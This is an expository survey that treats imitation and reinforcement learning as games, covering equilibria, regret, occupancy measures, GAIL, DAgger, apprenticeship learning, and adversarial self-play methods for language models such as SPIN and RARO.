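# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning as games among learning agents

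## Games, learning agents and the assumptions behind a rational player

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training an agent, which here means any system that observes a situation and chooses an action. An imitation learner learns to reproduce what an expert did in a set of demonstrations. A reinforcement learner learns without demonstrations by acting, receiving a number called a reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the idea of reinforcement learning to experiments in 1898 with cats in a puzzle box.

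Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some machine learning procedures train one component to compete against another, so the training itself is a game. Trained agents also often work among other agents, such as opponents at a poker table, cars at a junction or rival sellers' pricing programs. In both cases, researchers borrow terms used for rational players, such as "best response" and "equilibrium". How well these terms fit a learning agent depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

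### One learner in a fixed environment

The standard model of a task with a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that following it from that state yields on average.

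Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a small example by hand. An agent moves along a corridor with a left, a middle and a right cell. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent always moves right, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V(middle) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle), because a failed step leaves the agent with the same problem one period later. This gives a value of about 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 for the left cell, and no other policy does better.

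There is a second way to describe a policy, and imitation learning leans on it heavily. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) defines it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum adds up the chances of being in s at each time t. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains the bookkeeping behind it: the mass at a state equals whatever starts there plus the discounted mass that flows in from earlier states. For an agent starting in the left cell of the corridor, this yields an occupancy of 1.220 for the left cell and 1.071 for the middle one. Each visit to the middle cell pays 0.8 on average, and 0.8 × 1.071 is 0.857, the value computed above.

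That agreement is general, because a policy's return is always the sum of occupancy times reward over states and actions. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's therefore earns the same return as the expert under any reward function on states and actions, including one that nobody has written down. Policies and valid occupancy measures also correspond one to one, leaving aside states that a policy never reaches. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of valid measures as a convex polytope, a flat-sided region defined by linear constraints. Finding the best policy is therefore equivalent to maximising a linear function over that region.

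### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

The simplest game has no states. Each player picks an action once, and a matrix gives the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is the most studied example. *Simple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kimbrough and Lu, 2005) identifies the following payoffs as the most common in the literature on the game, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
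|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defection is the best response either way, and the matrix is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, each a best response to the others. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. The Nash gap of a set of strategies is the most any one player could gain by deviating alone. It is 0 at mutual defection and 2 at mutual cooperation.

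Some games have no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice. One example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In every cell of the matrix, one player would rather switch actions, and these switches cycle through the four cells forever. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0. A learner limited to deterministic policies cannot represent this equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán remarks that engineers tend to discover this only after it causes problems.

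In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. Dropping that requirement gives a looser kind of equilibrium, which the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, illustrates.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a shared signal that half the time tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise picks one at random to go straight while the other swerves. A driver who follows the signal averages 5.25. A driver who instead commits in advance to going straight meets a swerving opponent three times in four and also averages 5.25, while committing to swerving yields 5. Neither driver gains by committing in advance to one fixed action, which makes the signal's distribution over joint actions a coarse correlated equilibrium. Following the signal, the two drivers together average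 10.5, against at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium of this game.

The condition is weak, though. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always show the same sign, and each sign comes up a third of the time, both average 0. A player who instead committed to a fixed sign would also average 0, so this too is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who knew when the signal was rock could switch to paper and win every time.

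Regret makes the same comparison for a learner's actual history. It is how much less the learner earned over time than its best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. When every learner's average regret approaches zero, their joint play, averaged over time, comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose two players cooperate for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and earn 300 each. Constant defection against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so each player's regret is 200. But a partner who retaliates would not have made the same moves. Low regret is therefore a doubtful measure of success when players respond to each other, although it is a sensible one when the opponent's moves would have been the same anyway. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the standard definition is no longer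 adequate once an opponent adapts during play, and that researchers have proposed several replacements.

### Markov games, and the other agents as scenery

A Markov game, which game theorists usually call a stochastic game, is a multi-player decision process in which the next state and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. It replaces the single action and single reward of a Markov decision process with lists that have one entry per player. Each player has its own value function, which depends on every player's policy.

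That makes scores harder to interpret. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state zero-sum game in which the players alternate between matching pennies and a second matrix that favours the row player. When both sides play optimally, the row player's value is 4.74, but a fairly poor row policy earns 6.71 against an opponent that plays even worse. The return depends on both policies, so the row policy can only be judged on its own by playing it against a best response.

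Finding that best response is an ordinary single-agent problem if every other player keeps a fixed policy, because the other players can then be treated as part of the environment. For each action of the remaining player, averaging over the others' known action probabilities gives the probability of each next state and the expected reward. The result is a Markov decision process whose optimal policy is a best response. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) states the same fact for two-player zero-sum games as a step toward the Nash gap.

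The step works even for opponents with a memory, if the state includes what they remember. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, so its next move is part of the state its opponent faces. With γ at 0.9, always cooperating against it gives a discounted return of 30, alternating between defection and cooperation about 26.3, and always defecting 14. The best response is to cooperate throughout, although defection is the better choice in any single round.

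Once the other agents learn, the average is no longer taken over fixed behavior. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who tries it alone gets 1, and one who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 1 + 3q, which exceeds 3 only when q is greater than two thirds. If q crosses that threshold as the partner learns, the best action changes, even though the rules and payoffs stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the related observation that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed.

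Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. One comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first then adapts to the scissors, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. A single learner can also face a changing environment, for instance when a machine wears out. But *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) stresses that when several agents learn together, their updates can change what each of them experiences even if the environment itself is stable.

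Standard methods estimate values for a solution that changes as the other agents learn. Many algorithms reuse stored experience to save data, but that experience comes from earlier versions of the opponents. The value a learner ends up with is an average over successive versions of its opponents, and Garrido-Merchán points out that this is not the value of any fixed game. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which the Markov property fails for a learner that does not communicate with the others.

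Learning side by side can still go well. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that learners which ignore the problem may fail to converge in theory, outside a few special settings, yet can perform satisfactorily in practice. If each agent's update depends only on the current policies and recent experience, the joint policy follows a Markov chain, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out. No single agent normally observes the full state of that chain.

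### What counts as the player

In this field, "player" can mean three different things, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the others.

A player may be a component of a training procedure. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the two players are the policy being trained and a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward, and training updates the two in turn. This is a game in the mathematical sense, but both players are parts of one piece of software that one team runs for one purpose. An equilibrium of this game is a point where training could settle, and it doesn't show how the finished policy would treat another agent.

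A player can also be a learning rule, the procedure that changes a policy in response to experience. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) studies a meta-game in which each side moves once, by choosing an algorithm that then maps everything observed so far to the next strategy. The payoffs are long-run averages, and an equilibrium is a pair of algorithms in which neither side would want to replace its own. The assumption of rationality applies, if at all, to whoever chose the algorithm, while the algorithm itself may only make simple numerical adjustments.

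The most familiar sense is the trained policy that acts among others once training is over. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, distinguish the policy from the learning rule by defining an agent's strategy at deployment as the initial policy that training produced, paired with an update rule that adapts it during play. A frozen policy is the special case in which the update does nothing. They trained pricing agents in separate runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. When agents from different runs met without further adaptation, they could earn less than they would have at ordinary competitive prices. A learning rule that does well over a long training run can therefore produce a policy that does poorly against agents it did not train with.

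### Four assumptions

According to Kimbrough and Lu, classical game theory ordinarily assumes that players maximise their utility, that they know everything about the game and know that the others do too, and that they can calculate without limit. For learning agents, it is more useful to split the description of a rational player into four assumptions, because an agent can satisfy one and fail another.

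One assumption is that the agent pursues the payoffs written down in the model. The usual support for this is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Yang and Wang cite to justify maximising reward. It states that an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions if and only if they maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not show that this function is the reward a programmer used in training. The two differ little for a discriminator, because the optimiser works directly on its score. A trained policy may act long after the reward signal has gone, so what it pursues has to be determined empirically.

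Another assumption is that play reaches equilibrium, which rationality alone does not guarantee. *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions. With two players, each must know the other's payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects; those expectations then form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more, the players also need a common prior, meaning that their beliefs start from the same probabilities, and their expectations must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Examples in the paper show that these conditions cannot be relaxed much. A typical reinforcement learner has none of this knowledge and may have no representation of other players at all. Such learners can reach an equilibrium only through learning, and whether they do depends on the game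 and the learning rule.

The analysis may also assume that the agent allows for the others' learning. A best response takes the other players' strategies as fixed, so an agent can respond perfectly to its opponents' current strategies and still choose badly, because its choice affects what they learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms by how they handle changing opponents. The simplest ignore the change or forget old data. More elaborate ones prepare for a known set of opponent types or build models of new opponents as they appear, and the most elaborate model how the opponents reason. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) describes how a player who works out how the others learn may profit by abandoning its own learning rule and playing to teach them something that benefits it. If a description of a rational player doesn't address this assumption, it is unclear whether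 the agent only adapts to the others or also tries to influence what they learn.

The final assumption is that each agent chooses independently of the others. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) bases its theory on this assumption, with each participant acting without collaborating with anyone else. The probability of a joint action is then the product of the players' separate probabilities. The case for defection in the prisoner's dilemma depends on independence. If the column player cooperates with probability q whatever the row player does, the row player's expected payoff is 1 + 4q from defecting and 3q from cooperating, so defection is better by 1 + q for every q. If instead the two choices always match, as they would for two copies of one deterministic program with identical inputs, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3, and mutual defection, where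 each gets 1. Whether cooperation is then the rational choice is disputed, but the best-response argument no longer settles the question.

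## Imitating one expert as a game between a policy and a discriminator

Suppose an engineer has recordings of a skilled driver and wants a program that drives equally well, but nobody has written down a reward for the program to maximise. The most direct approach is behavioural cloning, which needs only the recordings and uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. When the cloned policy drives, a small steering error puts the car in a position that the recordings don't cover, which makes further errors more likely. The game approach starts instead from the value gap, the amount by which the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's.

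### From the value gap to a zero-sum game

Let an episode last T steps, without discounting, and let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The value gap is J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy. Nobody can compute it without knowing the reward. But if the true reward belongs to a known class of candidates, the gap under the true reward cannot exceed the largest gap under any candidate. It is convenient to flip the sign and write each candidate as a penalty f(s, a). If F(π, f) is the total penalty that π collects on average, then

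J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f of [F(π, f) − F(π_E, f)].

Choosing the policy that minimizes the right-hand side amounts to a zero-sum game. One player picks the policy, and the other, the discriminator, picks the penalty that best distinguishes the policy from the expert.

If the policy class contains the expert's policy, copying the expert makes the bracket zero for every f. The discriminator can also guarantee itself zero by penalising nothing, so the value of the game is zero. A policy that limits the discriminator's payoff to δ is within δ of the expert under the true reward, whichever candidate that is.

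The argument depends on the class of candidates. A small class may leave out the true reward, and then the inequality fails. A very large class includes penalties based on incidental details of the recordings, such as which side of a pothole the expert happened to pass on.

### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward belongs to a small class, the weighted sums w · φ(s) of k known features. In their example of highway driving, a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane preference and other factors. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not state the weights. The value of a policy is w · μ(π), where the vector μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature. If the learner's vector lies within ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for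 every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner never needs the true weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies and repeats. At the end it can mix the policies on the list by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. It can imitate the expert without discovering what the expert cares about, because the weights in the last round need not resemble the expert's own.

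Matching keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, which is a drawback when the expert is mediocre. Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limit by treating the problem explicitly as a matrix game. The matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, and each entry is the policy's total for that feature minus the expert's. One player picks weights on the rows, and the apprentice picks a mixture of columns. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad.

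Suppose the expert's totals on two good features are 8 and 6, and another policy reaches 9 and 7. It is ahead by 1 under any permitted weights, so the game is worth at least 1 to the apprentice. The discriminator cannot flip the sign to penalise this surplus, as it could in the previous section's game, so the apprentice may outperform the expert. The extra performance comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs, and if a sign is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies to the true reward.

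The matrix has a column for every deterministic policy, so it is too large to write out for a realistic task. Syed and Schapire used multiplicative weights, a rule that never needs the whole matrix. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then shrinks each feature's weight by a factor that depends exponentially on how well the apprentice does on that feature. The number of rounds grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Without demonstrations, the same algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case reward.

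### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Linear features limit what the discriminator can detect. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced them with a neural network.

Ho and Ermon first proved that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, followed by training a policy on that reward, is equivalent to seeking a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The method's restriction on the reward determines how closeness is measured. With no restriction, the policy must match the expert exactly. This is useless with finite recordings, because most state-action pairs never occur in them and the policy would have to avoid all of those pairs. Restricting the reward to linear features gives the earlier apprenticeship algorithms, which scale well but may miss real differences between the policy and the expert. Ho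 and Ermon looked for a restriction between these extremes and found one that measures closeness with a classifier.

The classifier D assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the learner's and low if it looks like the expert's. The discriminator maximises, and the policy minimises,

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))],

with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. Scale both occupancy measures to sum to 1, and call them ρ_π and ρ_E. For a fixed policy, the best classifier is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). If a pair takes up 3% of the learner's time and 1% of the expert's, D is 0.75, and the policy's cost for visiting it, log D, is −0.29. With the percentages reversed, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. Lower cost is better, so the policy moves towards pairs it has visited too rarely. When the two measures coincide, D is one half everywhere and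 the payoff is −log 4. Any mismatch raises the payoff by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

The policy and the discriminator both learn by gradient steps. Ho and Ermon limited how far the policy could move in each step because the gradient estimates are noisy.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true cost function. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with almost every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never passed 60%. Two methods with linear features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. On a simple reaching task, however, behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.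 Although GAIL generally needs few demonstrations, it had to interact with the environment about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning does with the true cost function, so it suits a simulator better than a real car.

### What the discriminator compares, and what an error costs

The discriminator in GAIL compares whole episodes of the learner with whole episodes of the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, set this beside two other comparisons that also bound the value gap. Write f(s, π) for the average penalty of the actions that π would take in state s. The three payoffs are

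U₁ = (1/T) × [Σ f(s, a) along the learner's episodes − Σ f(s, a) along the expert's episodes],

U₂ = (1/T) × Σ [f(s, π) − f(s, π_E)] over states the expert visits,

U₃ = (1/T) × Σ [f(s, π) − f(s, π_E)] over states the learner visits,

each averaged over episodes. U₁ is the game derived above, divided by T. The other two come from changing one action at a time. Let V_t be the total reward from following the expert for t steps and the learner afterwards. The value gap is V_T − V_0, which is the sum of the differences V_t − V_(t−1). The two policies in each difference part ways at a single action, in a state the expert reached, and the learner acts from then on. Comparing actions in the expert's states is therefore enough, provided that f stands for everything that follows from an action and not only its immediate penalty. This gives U₂. Exchanging the roles of learner and expert gives U₃.

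| Game | Runs the learner in the environment | Asks the expert for new actions | Value gap, worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (U₁) | Yes | No | Order εT | GAIL |
| Off-policy (U₂) | No | No | Order εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| On-policy (U₃) | Yes | Yes | Order εHT | DAgger |

ε is the error that remains when training stops, measured as the payoff the best discriminator can still get relative to the range of that game's payoff. T is the number of steps. In the reward game, f is a penalty for one step, so converting the average per step into a total multiplies the error by T. In the off-policy game, f is the total penalty over all remaining steps. That total can be as large as T, which multiplies the error by T a second time.

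The on-policy game replaces that second factor with the recoverability H, the most that one action, in any state, can change the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. H is small if the expert can undo any mistake in a step or two, but it can be as large as T if some mistakes are permanent.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, is the best-known on-policy imitation method. It runs the current policy, asks the expert which action to take in the states that policy reached, adds the answers to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. The data then includes states the learner reached by mistake, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. The method requires an expert who can supply these answers in every round.

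Matching actions can fail even when the learner can query such an expert. Swamy and colleagues built a toy task in which a drone flies through a forest and the expert swerves sometimes left and sometimes right. DAgger, trained to match the average action, flew straight into the first tree. A variant whose discriminator measured whether the drone swerved, in either direction, got through.

A small example, CLIFF, illustrates the bounds. The expert moves along a ledge. One action, which the expert never takes, leads over the edge into a state that no policy can leave. That action has a cost of 1, as does each later step at the bottom. Let T = 100 and ε = 0.001.

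In the reward game, the discriminator can penalise the fall and every step after it. A learner that takes the wrong action in the first state with probability 0.001, and never later, loses 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 in total, or 0.001 per step, which is the full permitted error ε. In the off-policy game, the discriminator only examines states on the ledge, because the expert never fell. The same mistake counts in only one step out of 100, so the learner can make it with probability 0.1 and still have an average error of 0.001. When that policy runs, it loses 0.1 × 100 = 10, which, constants aside, is 100 times the loss that the same ε allows in the reward game. The on-policy bound is also of order 10, because H equals T on the cliff. With H = 1 it would be of order 0.1.

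The smaller number is easy to misread because the reward game's error is not the learner's slip rate. Suppose a learner slips with probability 0.001 at every step along the ledge. It has fallen by step t with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, so its expected loss over 100 steps is about 4.9. In the reward game, that is an error of 0.049 per step, not 0.001. Slips would have to become about fifty times rarer to bring the error down to 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that where mistakes are permanent, the slip rate must shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep the loss from growing quadratically, whatever feedback the learner gets.

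The quadratic bound is a worst case. In the same paper's experiments on two simulated robot tasks, cloning recovered the optimal policy once it had enough data. On one of the tasks, a method that plays the reward game reached a strong policy with far fewer demonstrations.

### Solving the game

All these guarantees assume that we can find an approximate equilibrium. The standard method is for one player to follow a no-regret rule, whose average regret approaches zero, while the other best responds. In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the discriminator follows the no-regret rule. In round i it picks a penalty fᵢ, and the policy player then chooses the policy πᵢ that minimises U(π, fᵢ). After N rounds, let π̄ be the mixture that draws one of the N policies at the start of each episode, let f̄ be the average penalty, and let R be the discriminator's average regret.

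By the definition of regret, no fixed penalty would have earned the discriminator more than R above its actual average:

max over f of U(π̄, f) ≤ (1/N) Σ U(πᵢ, fᵢ) + R.

Each πᵢ is a best response, so it does at least as well as the expert's policy would against fᵢ, and the expert's policy always scores zero. Every U(πᵢ, fᵢ) is therefore at most zero, and

max over f of U(π̄, f) ≤ R.

No discriminator can score more than R against the mixture π̄. For any policy π, U(π, f̄) is at least (1/N) Σ U(πᵢ, fᵢ), because πᵢ was the best response to fᵢ in each round. By the first inequality, this average is at least max over f of U(π̄, f) − R. So neither player can gain more than R by deviating from the pair (π̄, f̄), and the pair approaches an equilibrium as R approaches zero. The argument also works with the players' roles exchanged.

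The proof applies to the mixture, and the latest policy can behave quite differently. For example, an expert might turn left at a junction half the time and right otherwise. If the discriminator penalises left turns, the policy's best response is to turn right every time. If the discriminator then responds only to this latest policy, it penalises right turns, and the policy switches to turning left every time. The mixture over many rounds matches the expert, although no single policy in it does. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this loop, in which the discriminator loses every round, and recommends multiplicative weights instead. Rewarding the policy for randomness also helps, because its best response then changes gradually and training can settle on one policy.

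The proof also requires exact best responses and payoffs that are linear in both players' choices. Swamy and colleagues' efficiency theorem covers problems with finitely many states and an unrestricted policy class. GAIL takes gradient steps on two neural networks, so it has neither exact best responses nor linear payoffs, and its success on the control tasks is an empirical finding.

The reward game can also require a lot of computation. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and no other errors, Syed and Schapire's bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.3 after about 104,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a complete Markov decision process. Actual runs may need far fewer rounds, but solving even one of these problems can be very hard. A tree with two actions per step and 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, roughly 10³⁰, and the policy player in the reward game may have to search among all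 of them. The off-policy game compares two actions at each of the 100 states on the expert's path, for a total of 200 options.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the standard procedure needs a number of interactions exponential in T just to get within half of the best possible value of the expert. They instead start the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to find those states itself. This makes the number of interactions polynomial, but the value gap can again grow as εT², because the learner no longer practises reaching those states by itself.

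Such a learner can still do better than a clone. In one of the paper's examples, the expert stays in the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. If the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, moving up at the first step makes the slip harmless. The learner can discover this through practice runs, while a clone copies the expert and stays in the middle. The paper's practical algorithm mixes both kinds of starting state, and it learned more efficiently than standard inverse reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks.

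### Language models that imitate written answers

For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the episode ends after that one action. Matching occupancy measures therefore reduces to matching the expert's distribution of responses to each prompt. The expert is usually a dataset of answers, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on it is behavioural cloning.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, improves a model by contrasting the dataset's answers with answers from the model's previous version. It has no separate discriminator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain where the second player went. Suppose a reward r is given, and the old model πₖ changes so as to maximise that reward minus β times its divergence from its old self. The solution gives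 each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to πₖ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/πₖ(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so every new model π corresponds to a reward and vice versa. Picking the reward that best separates the expert's answers from the old model's therefore also picks the next model. If π makes the expert's answer twice as probable as before and the old model's answer half as probable, the two answers' rewards differ by 2β log 2, or about 1.39β. Once the old model's answers have the same distribution as the expert's, no reward separates them on average, and training has reached equilibrium. Li and colleagues extend this correspondence to methods that learn from preferences.

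They also prove that a general version of the procedure approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds, if rewards stay within a fixed range. Like the proof above, this one applies to the average over rounds, but practitioners deploy the last model. SPIN also doesn't meet the condition on rewards, because its rewards depend on a ratio of probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. In Li and colleagues' runs, the size of SPIN's gradients started near 10⁴ and fell to about 10⁻⁴. Their variant keeps rewards bounded, and its gradients stayed between 10 and 100.

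Stability made a modest difference to test scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 after supervised fine-tuning (plain cloning), 68.3 after three rounds of SPIN and 71.9 after three rounds of the bounded variant.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) keeps the discriminator, which it calls a critic, and trains it to reason in text before it decides. The method, RARO, is for tasks where good answers exist but no program can check a new one. The discriminator receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the discriminator picks the policy's answer. The same language model plays both roles, and each training batch trains it on both.

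Cai and colleagues evaluated RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem to a prompt, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than the original human poem. The baselines that use no verifier were supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on explanations the model wrote for the expert's answers, repeated preference optimisation in favour of the expert's answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer. Where a verifier existed, they also trained with it for comparison.

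| Task and model size | RARO | Best baseline without a verifier | Gain | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 40.7% | 13.7 points | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 57.5% | 49.3% | 8.2 points | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7 billion | 25.0% | 5.9% | 19.1 points | None available |

The poetry test had 256 prompts, so the win rates correspond to about 64 and 15 winning poems. If the judge could not tell a policy's poems from the human poets' poems, the policy would win about half the time, so the imitation is still far from complete.

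The discriminator can also call a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, a tie gives the discriminator a reward of 0.55 and the policy a reward of 0.6. If the discriminator cannot distinguish two answers and has to pick one, it is right half the time and averages 0.5, so it does better to call a tie unless its confidence is above 55%. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1 that would teach it nothing. In the DeepMath runs, the discriminator settled at calling ties about 70% of the time.

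Without the tie option, accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out chance. The tie option also means the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 1 when the discriminator names an answer and to 1.15 when it calls a tie. The proof above therefore doesn't apply to the game with ties.

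The tie option can also fail. When Cai and colleagues removed the discriminator's reasoning step, it called a tie every time and the policy stopped learning. In a separate ablation, they removed the store of past answers that supplies half of the discriminator's training examples. The policy then cycled through tricks that the discriminator had forgotten, and accuracy dropped to 35.4%.

The discriminator remains useful after training. When it judged a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the largest model, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Training both roles made each step 15% to 32% slower than training with a verifier, and on Countdown RARO also needed more steps, because the discriminator first has to learn to judge answers. On poetry, the rewards of both roles oscillated during training, although quality rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether this was harmful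 instability or a sign that several styles of poem are equally good.

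## Reward maximisation and preference learning as games

A second player can also help when there is no expert to imitate. Sometimes the designer knows exactly what the agent should achieve, but no fixed reward expresses it.

### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

Suppose an inspection robot visits one of two rooms each day, and its owner wants it to divide its visits evenly. If one room has a higher reward, the best policy is to visit that room every day. If the rewards are equal, visiting the same room every day is still as good as splitting the visits. No fixed reward therefore makes the even split the only optimal policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but some goals do not.

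Return is a linear function of the occupancy measure d, but the owner's goal is nonlinear and belongs to a wider class, in which the agent minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function f(d). For the even split, f(d) = Σ d log d, the negative entropy. If d is scaled to sum to 1, f is lowest when the agent visits everything equally often. Researchers call this goal pure exploration.

Fenchel duality turns such a problem into a game. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes: at each point one plane touches the function, and the others lie on or below it. If λ is the slope of a plane and −f*(λ) its intercept, then

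f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)], where f*(λ) = max over d of [λ · d − f(d)].

Minimising f is therefore the same as solving

min over d of max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)].

This is a zero-sum game. A policy player picks d, and a cost player picks λ, which assigns a cost to every state and action. Once λ is fixed, f*(λ) is a constant, and the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

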